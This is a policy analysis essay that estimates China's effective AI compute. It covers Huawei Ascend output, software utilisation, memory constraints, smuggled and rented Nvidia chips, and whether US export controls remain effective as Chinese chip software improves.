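To turn a count of chips at their rated speed into effective compute, an analyst multiplies it by utilisation and availability, which both depend on software:

effective compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × availability

Suppose a lab has 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with a rated speed of about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% utilisation and 75% availability, they deliver an average of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion and delivers about 356 trillion at 40% utilisation and 90% availability. The Ascend cluster therefore delivers as much compute as about 4,900 H100s, compared with the 7,900 that rated speeds alone would suggest.

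| Input | Where it comes from | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Company reports, market research, estimates of memory supply, satellite images of data centres | Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output run from 1 to 2 million |
| Rated speed | The maker's specifications | Small for a known chip, large if the version or number format is unknown |
| Utilisation | Labs' training reports | Roughly 20% to 40% on large Ascend runs after tuning |
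| Availability | Failure logs, which labs rarely publish | 40% to 96% |

Multiplying the two software inputs gives 8% to 38% of rated speed, a nearly fivefold range. The estimates of Huawei's output differ by only a factor of two, so software is usually the larger unknown for a single cluster. The extremes partly cancel out across a whole country, but most published utilisation figures come from expert labs, so the national average should be lower than those figures.

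A utilisation figure also applies only to the system it was measured on. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can send data to every other at full speed. Huawei's new systems link up to 8,192 chips, and data between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. A job that keeps most of its traffic between neighbouring chips may run well on such a system, while one that sends more data between distant chips may run badly.

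### Huawei's output in 2026

*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, the September 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI that Somala and Bye summarised, gives the most detailed public estimate of Huawei's production. It states compute in H100-equivalents. For most chips, it divides the rated 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The 910C does not support the 8-bit format FP8, so the study compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's.

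The study estimates how much memory Huawei has from each source, and from that how many chips it can finish. The last two columns below show those counts multiplied by the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, low bandwidth | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
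| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | About 880,000 |

About a third of these chips, accounting for 43% of the compute, rely on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and subtracts the stacks used in Huawei's earlier chips. The smuggling figures are much less reliable because they are based on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

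Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is 3.8% of that, because it makes about a quarter as many chips and their rated speed averages about a seventh of that of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the study's uncertainty, Huawei's share is only 6%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and the site's cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have nearly 1.2 million, more than Huawei's output for the year.

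Other evidence roughly supports the production estimate. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026, or two million in an aggressive case. Even two million would come to about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei would need to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That is possible, since the 950DT was not due until the last quarter, but the first-half figure gives some reason to expect a lower total.

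### What the software adjustment does to Huawei's share

The 3.8% figure does not include any discount for software. Epoch AI thinks the chips' real performance is probably lower than their H100-equivalents suggest because CANN is less mature than CUDA. To adjust for this, multiply Huawei's share by the ratio of the two companies' utilisation. The utilisation figures here are illustrative:

| Utilisation on Huawei's chips | Utilisation on Nvidia's chips | Huawei's effective output as a share of Nvidia's |
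|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 40% | 9.6% |

For Huawei to match Nvidia's output through utilisation alone, its chips would need to run at 40% × 23 million ÷ 880,000, or about 1,045% of their rated speed. Even at 100% utilisation, Huawei would have less than a tenth of Nvidia's effective output. The 60% case is optimistic, since utilisation on large Ascend runs will probably not exceed 40% to 50%.

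The same calculation can include availability. If Huawei's chips run at 30% utilisation and 75% availability, and Nvidia's at 40% and 90%, the share falls to 2.4%.

The change still matters to Chinese labs. Raising utilisation from 30% to 40% on Huawei's 2026 output adds a third to its effective compute, as much as half a million more chips would add at 30%. But the increase barely affects the comparison with Nvidia, because Huawei starts from such a small share. An analyst should report both the change in China's own compute and the change in its share, since either alone can mislead.

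### The memory limit and the projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. The study then estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, most of which would come from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. In the model, CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65%, because other Chinese chip designers need it too. A smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sends all of it to Huawei. Chips are finished five months after work on the wafers begins.

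These are the resulting gaps between Nvidia and a Huawei that depends entirely on Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | About 200 | About 100 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

The total compute gap is the product of the first two rows. China's memory shortage eases substantially by 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve faster, so Huawei still makes only about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The amount of memory on Nvidia's future Rubin Ultra chip is a large unknown. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. With more memory per chip, the same supply of HBM would make fewer chips. Even at the extremes of the study's uncertainty, the total compute gap stays above a factor of 20.

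Huawei's 3.8% share in 2026 can't be compared directly with its 1% share in 2028, because the first figure includes chips with foreign HBM or low-bandwidth memory and the second leaves them out. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share doubles from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. The 1% figure therefore excludes any chips with smuggled memory and any new version of the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's chips in 2026. Huawei's published plans show no sign of more low-bandwidth designs, but a severe enough shortage could change them.

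If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise considerably, to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

For 2030, the study gives only a rough, optimistic scenario. In it, China's memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year and use 30% of them for HBM, an 18-fold increase since the end of 2026. Huawei makes only its Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, so the study assumes 384 gigabytes of memory and eight times the 950's speed. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The percentage would be lower relative to Nvidia's 2030 output, since Nvidia will presumably keep growing.

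Software would matter more in that scenario. If Huawei's chips ran at 60% utilisation and Nvidia's at 40%, Huawei's 2030 output would provide 18% to 27% of the effective compute of Nvidia's 2028 output. The same advantage would raise Huawei's 2028 output only from 1% to 1.5% of Nvidia's. Better software multiplies the effective compute of whatever hardware Huawei can make, so relaxing the controls on memory or chipmaking equipment would also make software gains more valuable.

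### Why China's total rises by less than Ascend's utilisation

Huawei's output is only part of China's compute. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rent abroad, and better software for Chinese chips does not make those any faster. A weighted average accounts for the difference:

total effective compute = total rated compute × [d × c + (1 − d) × n]

Here *d* is the share of rated compute on Chinese chips, *c* is the average utilisation of those chips, and *n* is the average utilisation of Nvidia's. The formula assumes equal availability. If *d* and *n* are both 40% and *c* rises from 25% to 37.5%, the effective compute of the Chinese chips rises by 50%, but total effective compute rises by only about 15%, from 34% to 39% of the rated total.

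The hardest input to find is *d*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers an estimate from all four sources, mostly as of the end of 2025:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Imported legally, mostly from Nvidia | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
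| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The domestic share depends on which of these the analyst includes, and so does the gain from software. The last column uses the same rise in utilisation as before, from 25% to 37.5%:

| What the total includes | Domestic share | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips and legal imports | 66% | 28% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 50% | 19% |
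| The same, plus rented chips | 32% | 11% |

Software's estimated effect on China's total is thus more than twice as large when only official sales are counted as when smuggled and rented chips are included. The last row is the right one for judging what Chinese labs can do, because a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to its owner as one trained in Beijing.

The ranges in the first table are wide because smuggled and rented chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled stock higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines indictments and press investigations of missing chips with reports on the number of black-market sellers and the size of their orders. Using its central figure would lower the domestic share of all compute only from 32% to 30%. The figure for rented chips is even less certain because it includes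 a guess at undiscovered deals.

A companion article in ChinaTalk worked from demand instead, estimating how much compute China's AI industry needs for its workloads, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their results until they had finished, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring about the total. However, the second analyst describes the demand method as less precise and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The agreement also doesn't confirm the split between Chinese and foreign chips.

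Some of this Nvidia hardware may not reach 40% utilisation. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips, so faults may keep more of them idle. It also questions whether Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, given the delay in sending data abroad. This concern seems overstated, because the chips in a training run need fast links to one another, and a slow link from the data centre to Beijing matters little. If smuggled and rented chips run at lower utilisation than assumed, Chinese chips account for more of the total compute delivered, and better software for them has a larger effect.

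### The domestic share at the end of 2026

Sales figures from 2026 point to a much higher domestic share than 32%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) reported that Chinese chips had more than half of the market. IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% for the first half of the year and Huawei's at 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3% (凤凰网).

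But IDC's shares are based on the number of chips, which differ greatly in speed, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. Nvidia could therefore have added either more or less computing power than Huawei. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in those six months. If they were all H200s, they would add about 680,000 H100-equivalents, twice as much as Huawei's chips. If they were all H20s, the slow version Nvidia designed for China, they would add only about 100,000, less than a third of Huawei's contribution.

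One year's sales also change the accumulated stock only gradually. Huawei's estimated 2026 production of 880,000 H100-equivalents would bring the stock of Chinese chips to about 1.8 million. The domestic share at the end of the year would then be about 48% if nothing else changed, or about 40% if China also received the 678,000 Nvidia chips as H200s. Further smuggling would lower the share, while sales by other Chinese chip makers would raise it a little. The 40% in the worked example is therefore a reasonable planning figure for late 2026, though perhaps slightly low.

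If rented compute disappeared, Chinese chips' share of China's compute could rise quickly. Chinese software would then look more important, but China would have less compute overall. In October the South China Morning Post put rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That forecast came before the remote-access rule of November, so it is probably now too high. Raising utilisation from 25% to 37.5% on 1.8 million H100-equivalents adds the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s running at full rated speed, while losing 1 million rented H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation removes the equivalent of about 410,000.

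### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the number of chips as fixed, but software also determines how many chips are worth using. About half of Huawei's 2026 output is 950PRs, which are much more useful if the operator's software can reserve them for prefill. Without such software, many of them might do little useful work, even though they count in full towards the 880,000 H100-equivalents.

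This could eventually affect production too, because China can make low-bandwidth memory in much larger quantities than HBM. If new serving software or model designs needed less bandwidth, Huawei could sell more chips without HBM. Epoch AI raises this possibility but notes that the same advances would help Nvidia, which also faces a shortage of memory.

Software matters similarly for smaller chip makers. ChinaTalk lists nine besides Huawei, which together have about 1.2 million chips. That is almost as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but they provide only about 204,000 H100-equivalents. If half of that capacity is idle because few developers can program the chips, making all of it usable would raise China's usable domestic compute by about 13%, even if the utilisation of chips already in use stayed the same.

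However, labs could not add the smaller makers' chips to a large Ascend training run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham explain that the chips use different software, communication systems and number formats, and find little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makers' products. Platforms such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink can instead assign each type of chip its own jobs. The smaller makers' chips could then run experiments and serve models, which would free Ascend chips for training.

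Software can also improve serving more than training, because better batching and speculative decoding can produce more tokens from the same chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving engine and 9,228 with another, at about the same response speed. This nearly fivefold difference is far outside the range the training formula suggests.

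Rated arithmetic speed is a poor measure of serving capacity because serving also depends on memory bandwidth. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output is about 0.5% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed but 1.4% by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Analysts should therefore estimate training and serving capacity separately, and use measured tokens for serving wherever they exist.

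The formula also doesn't count gains from designing a model around its chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham describe how Meituan did this with LongCat-2.0. A block of 135 billion parameters stores common patterns of tokens, which the model looks up instead of calculating, and this moves some work from arithmetic to memory. Meituan also divided the training work among its chips in six ways and arranged the cluster to suit, which it says raised throughput by about 30%.

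Such designs can make utilisation misleading. Suppose a new design halves the number of operations in a training run but lowers utilisation from 40% to 30%. By the formula, effective compute falls by a quarter, even though the run finishes in a third less time. American labs can also make their models more efficient, so only the part of the gain that depends on the particular chip changes the comparison between Ascend and Nvidia.

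### Common errors

Analysts often mistakenly discount for software twice. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's, so the 60% already includes a practical loss of about a quarter, the same as running at 30% utilisation instead of 40%. An analyst who starts from 60% and then multiplies by 30/40 gets 45%, which undercounts the chip by a quarter. The estimate that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of an Ascend chip also already includes utilisation. It is safest to start from rated speed and apply each discount once. An analyst who starts from a measurement needs to know what the test included.

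The opposite mistake is to apply a measured ratio to chips it does not describe. Three to five Ascend 950DTs can replace one GB300 for serving, but only about 320,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million 2026 chips are 950DTs, and Nvidia's output includes Rubin chips, which are faster than the GB300. Dividing all 1.5 million chips by that ratio would put Huawei's serving capacity at about 5% to 8% of Nvidia's, but this estimate ignores both differences.

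Another error is to compare one year's output with a stock built up over several years. Huawei's 2026 production of 880,000 H100-equivalents is easy to confuse with China's existing stock of 904,000 from domestic makers because the figures are so close. Dividing the stock by Nvidia's 2026 output gives 3.9%, which seems to confirm the 3.8% but is meaningless. Recorded sales can also run ahead of working capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts chips when the maker records the revenue, which can be when a server assembler receives them, and installation can take weeks or months more.

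Estimates of China's share of world compute also vary with what the analyst counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the stock at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. In October, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's total, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about 14% of the world's stock. The gap between 5% and 14% mostly reflects these different definitions, so the three figures do not show growth over time.

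Mixing number formats causes errors of a factor of two or more, because most chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. China reached 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) of 16-bit AI compute by June 2025, according to official data in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025). Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by its 8-bit speed, which many H100-equivalent figures use, would give only about 400,000. Using Nvidia's headline speeds can add another factor of two, because they often assume "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the operations.

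The choice of number format can also change which of two chips looks better. The Ascend 950 has a total processing performance of about 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the older 910C, and McGuire takes the decline as a possible sign that Huawei's suppliers are struggling. But the 950 is faster for a lab that trains in FP8, as DeepSeek does. Such a lab can use the 950's full 1,000 trillion operations per second, while on a 910C it would have to train in 16-bit numbers at 780 trillion.

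National totals also depend on the number format. The estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's 2026 output counts each 910C as 0.79 of an H100, based on 16-bit performance. For training in FP8, an H100 runs twice as fast but a 910C does not, so each 910C is worth only 0.39 of an H100. Huawei's 2026 output then falls to about 710,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of Nvidia's. This loss comes from the 910C's hardware, so better software can recover little of it.

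## Whether denying chips still works once the software is good

Good software removes the penalty for using Chinese chips, but it doesn't increase the supply of them. To judge how much leverage the controls would keep, suppose CANN matched CUDA tomorrow. Ascend chips would be as easy to program as Nvidia's, reach the same utilisation and fail as rarely, but nothing else would change.

| Control | What China would still lack | What the better software could recover |
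|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Nvidia's current chips, each several times as fast as an Ascend 950 | Nothing beyond the Ascend chip's own rated speed |
| HBM | Memory for more accelerators | Some of the loss, by making chips with slower memory useful |
| Chipmaking equipment | Denser circuits and more working chips per wafer | Very little |
| Foundry services | Ascend chips made in Taiwan or South Korea | Nothing |
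| Remote access | Large blocks of rented Nvidia chips | A quicker move to Ascend, if the lab can get the chips |

### What each control would still withhold

Even with good software for Chinese chips, export controls on finished chips would still make computing slower and more expensive for Chinese companies. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, while the Ascend 950 can perform only 2 quadrillion, according to Epoch AI. At assumed prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so a Chinese company is at less of a disadvantage when serving models on Ascend than when training them on it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200,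 which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

Relaxing the control on chip sales would add more to China's compute than perfect software would. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year. They would add about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Raising utilisation on Huawei's chips from 40% to an impossible 100% would add only 1.5 times that output.

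Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. SemiAnalysis counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of such Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's data. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, which would be above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents but within its range. Smuggling weakens the controls however good Huawei's CANN software is, because the smuggled chips already run on mature software.

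The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited Huawei's output in 2025 less than analysts expected. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 complete chips, because it was short of HBM. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000 chips. Stockpiled and smuggled memory apparently reduced the control's effect, so 2027 will be a better test of it.

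Software can make up for more of the loss under controls on memory than under any other hardware control, as the use of the 950PR for prefill shows. According to Chi and Xu, MiniMax goes further with its M4 model, using solid-state drives, the ordinary storage in a computer, directly in its calculations. Such methods reduce the need for scarce memory, but they suit some workloads much better than others.

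Export controls on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, on older processes. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. According to an Asia Society commentary, SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. Huawei also cut the area of each processor die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably to lose fewer dies to defects. Better kernels may make a chip with a few dead cores easier to use, but they cannot increase the number of transistors SMIC can make.

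Foundry controls failed in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in breach of US rules, according to McGuire. At two dies per chip, that is enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, as many chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. Mature software would make each die more valuable to Chinese labs, which would increase the reward for evading the controls.

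Losing access to rented chips would hurt a Chinese lab less if CANN were as good as CUDA, because the lab could move its work to Ascend in days, though it would still need the Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the remote-access rule. It thinks Chinese labs may train at home and serve users abroad.

Even a rule on renting with no loopholes would not stop people abroad from using Chinese models on American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's lead in data centres also helps Chinese models spread. If an American cloud company downloads an open model and serves it to European customers, no Chinese company rents the chips. The model's developer earns little, but gains influence without using any of its own compute.

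### One large training run

How much these losses matter depends on what China wants the compute for. If a country has enough chips to complete a training run, having ten times as many would only make that run faster.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham work through a run the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that Western commentators have described as frontier-class. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens, so Cunningham borrows LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion. By the six-operations rule:

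6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵, or 10% more. The difference is small for a rule accurate only to an order of magnitude. The table uses the published figure so that the durations match.

| 50,000 chips | Days for 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, slowest case | 146 |
| Ascend 950DT, central case | 49 |
| Ascend 950DT, fastest case | 33 |
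| Ascend 950DT with software equal to Nvidia's | 31 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About 5 |

All rows except the fourth are Cunningham's. His central case implies that each 950DT delivers about 113 trillion operations per second, or 23% of its 16-bit rated speed of roughly 500 trillion. That is consistent with 30% utilisation and 75% availability. The fourth row uses 40% and 90% instead. The 90% matches Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 run, which according to Lockwood made useful progress 90% of the time on 8,192 Nvidia GB200s, though a cluster six times as large would fail more often.

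Equal software would therefore cut the run from seven weeks to about a month. The same number of GB300s would still finish in five days, and most of the remaining difference comes from the hardware. For a lab that needs one good model, a month is acceptable, and so is today's central case of seven weeks. Only the slowest case, at nearly five months, would be a serious handicap.

A cluster of 50,000 950DTs would use 16% of the roughly 320,000 that Huawei will make in 2026. A lab willing to wait 90 days would need only about 27,000, or 8%. But the lab also needs chips for its earlier experiments, so Cunningham estimates that the whole programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. The 950DTs made in 2026 could support three to six such programmes if nobody used them for anything else. The chip was due only in the last quarter of that year, so most of the work could not begin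 before 2027.

Denial cannot reliably prevent a run of this size, then, and better software makes it easier still. The controls could matter more if the threshold rises. McGuire cites growth of 4.2 times a year since 2018 in the compute behind frontier training runs. Starting from K3 and keeping the 90-day schedule, the number of 950DTs grows as follows:

| Size of run | Chips with current software | Chips with software equal to Nvidia's |
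|---|---|---|
| K3, 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | 27,000 | 17,000 |
| One year of growth, 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 113,000 | 71,000 |
| Two years of growth, 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 476,000 | 298,000 |

At this rate, doubling utilisation offsets about six months of growth, and Huawei cannot double it every six months, but its hardware output is growing too. Epoch AI projects nearly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which equals almost two million 950DTs. The largest run in the table would take about a quarter of that year's output with current software and 15% with equal software. China could still do it, but would have to give one project a large share of its best chips.

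K3 may be too low a starting point. Its estimated compute is only about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. If the best American models use ten times as much compute as K3, a comparable run would need 270,000 950DTs for 90 days, which is most of the 2026 output. The table will need recalculating whenever a lab discloses the size of a frontier run.

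### Experiments, users and automated research

Most uses of compute have no such threshold. With twice the compute, a lab can try twice as many ideas before its final run, and a cloud company can serve roughly twice as many customers. On these grounds, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, predicted that Chinese labs would match American models while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. On this view, total compute limits how much work all the models can do, which a benchmark score for the best single model doesn't measure.

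Total compute matters more when AI does research. If a lab uses AI agents as researchers, its compute determines how many it can run and how many experiments they can do. If four Ascend 950DTs match one GB300, a lab with 100,000 950DTs could run about as many agents as one with 25,000 GB300s. The agents' discoveries might then improve the next generation of agents, so even a modest shortage of compute could leave a lab further behind with each generation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis of where US technology controls might go next, treats this self-improvement as central to the debate.

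Software parity would do little to close the gap in total compute between American and Chinese labs. Suppose American labs have five times as much effective compute as Chinese ones, and Chinese chips provide 40% of China's rated compute. Raising those chips from 30% utilisation and 75% availability to parity at 40% and 90% would increase China's effective compute by about 18%, leaving American labs with about 4.3 times as much.

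China could get more from its chips by concentrating them. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that even rich American companies hold only part of their country's compute. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. ChinaTalk estimated that China had about 14% of the world's compute, so a single Chinese project with half of China's share would have about 7%, similar to OpenAI.

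That comparison understates how hard it would be to concentrate China's chips in one project. The Chinese total includes smuggled chips scattered among many owners, rented chips that the new rule may remove, and chips from a dozen makers that cannot work together on one training run. Good software on Ascend would help a national project absorb Huawei's share, but the project would also have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers and already report having too few.

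### What Chinese labs report

If good software were enough to overcome denial, the labs that use Chinese chips most skilfully should have stopped complaining about compute. They haven't.

On 6 December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100, said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, and promised a stronger version soon. MiniMax had redesigned the model and its hardware setup because of the shortage. Chi and Xu reported Yan's remarks in the state-run *Global Times*, in an article celebrating progress on domestic chips, so the newspaper had no evident reason to exaggerate the problem. Yan may have had a reason to exaggerate it, since a shortage is a convenient explanation for a model's weaknesses.

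DeepSeek is a more direct test. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek cut off long conversations for non-paying users, imposed daily caps and limited the length of their input. By then DeepSeek was already serving customers on Ascend, and within weeks it published the production code. A company can evidently have excellent serving software and still be short of chips. A year earlier, DeepSeek had named access to compute as its biggest constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model.

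Other companies report delays and limits:

- **Tencent** said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).
- **Alibaba** expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. It also warned that the remote-access rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad, as Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reported.
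- **Zhipu** capped new subscriptions to its coding service at 20% of the earlier daily number after the release of its GLM-4.7 model, according to the Asia Society commentary.

A shortage alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it. Demand for AI is growing everywhere, and McGuire says Nvidia can barely supply its American customers. A company may also limit free users to save money. Tencent's delay and Alibaba's forecast are better evidence, because both companies are large and profitable and had strong reasons not to disappoint investors. An analyst at Counterpoint Research also links the delay and the forecast to the chip controls. How much the controls will delay Tencent's model is unknown.

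Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese labs' shortage of compute partly to the export controls and partly to limited capital, especially at start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and that sanctions make their compute about 60% more expensive. On these estimates, China would get 16% as much new compute as the United States with the sanctions and 25% without them, so lower spending explains more of the gap than the sanctions do.

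McGuire responds that Chinese companies spend less because they cannot buy the chips. Recent evidence supports this for the strongest companies. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the July–September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), and Chan says the company has a strong cash buffer. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its funding round, and investors offered more than it wanted. Smaller labs may well be short of both money and chips. Better software is especially valuable to them because it gets more work from each chip they can afford.

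### The argument over whether denial works

McGuire and Epoch AI hold that the hardware gap matters more than software. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that Huawei could increase its chip production a hundredfold by 2027 and still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 3.8% of Nvidia's, which is close to McGuire's aggressive case and above the main one, which was under 3%. Even with perfect utilisation, Huawei would have less than a tenth of Nvidia's effective output, so the argument still holds once the software is good.

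The argument's weakness is that Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's doesn't show what China can do. That share could fall to 1% in 2028 even as Huawei's output rises and Chinese labs train models they can't train today. The argument should convince an official who wants to keep the United States ahead in total compute, but it is much less useful to one who wants to keep China from building a particular dangerous model.

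Cunningham argues that controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models and clusters rather than whether they can build the models. The K3 calculation, LongCat-2.0 and M4's redesign support this view, as does DeepSeek's V4, which Shan and colleagues describe as partly designed for inference on Ascend.

Cunningham's conclusion is persuasive for any one model of about K3's size, but less so for a whole industry, because constraints that leave one model possible can still reduce the number of models, delay them and restrict who may use them. A lab that chooses a model's shape to save memory may also give up a design that would have learned better, and outsiders can't observe that loss because the lab never trained the other model.

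The strongest criticism of the controls is that they did little to stop China and created a competitor. Kumar (2025), a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that advanced chips merely make AI cheaper, and that China can save money elsewhere through better algorithms, cheaper engineers, strong networking and abundant power. Many applications, including facial recognition, medical imaging and logistics, run on simple models and chips that China can make itself, Kumar adds. Kumar also argues that the controls lost American companies a huge market and set off a wave of Chinese investment.

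Kumar is right that denying chips barely affects small models. For large models, the argument depends on whether export controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies or limit its quantity. A company that pays 60% more for compute can make up the difference with money or clever software. But if there isn't enough memory to make more chips, a company that spends more mostly takes chips away from others. Alibaba's slower growth despite its cash suggests that quantity is now a limit. The labs' complaints a year later count against Kumar's suggestion that the benefits of the most advanced models might be levelling off, since compute would not be the labs' biggest constraint if more of it no longer improved their models.

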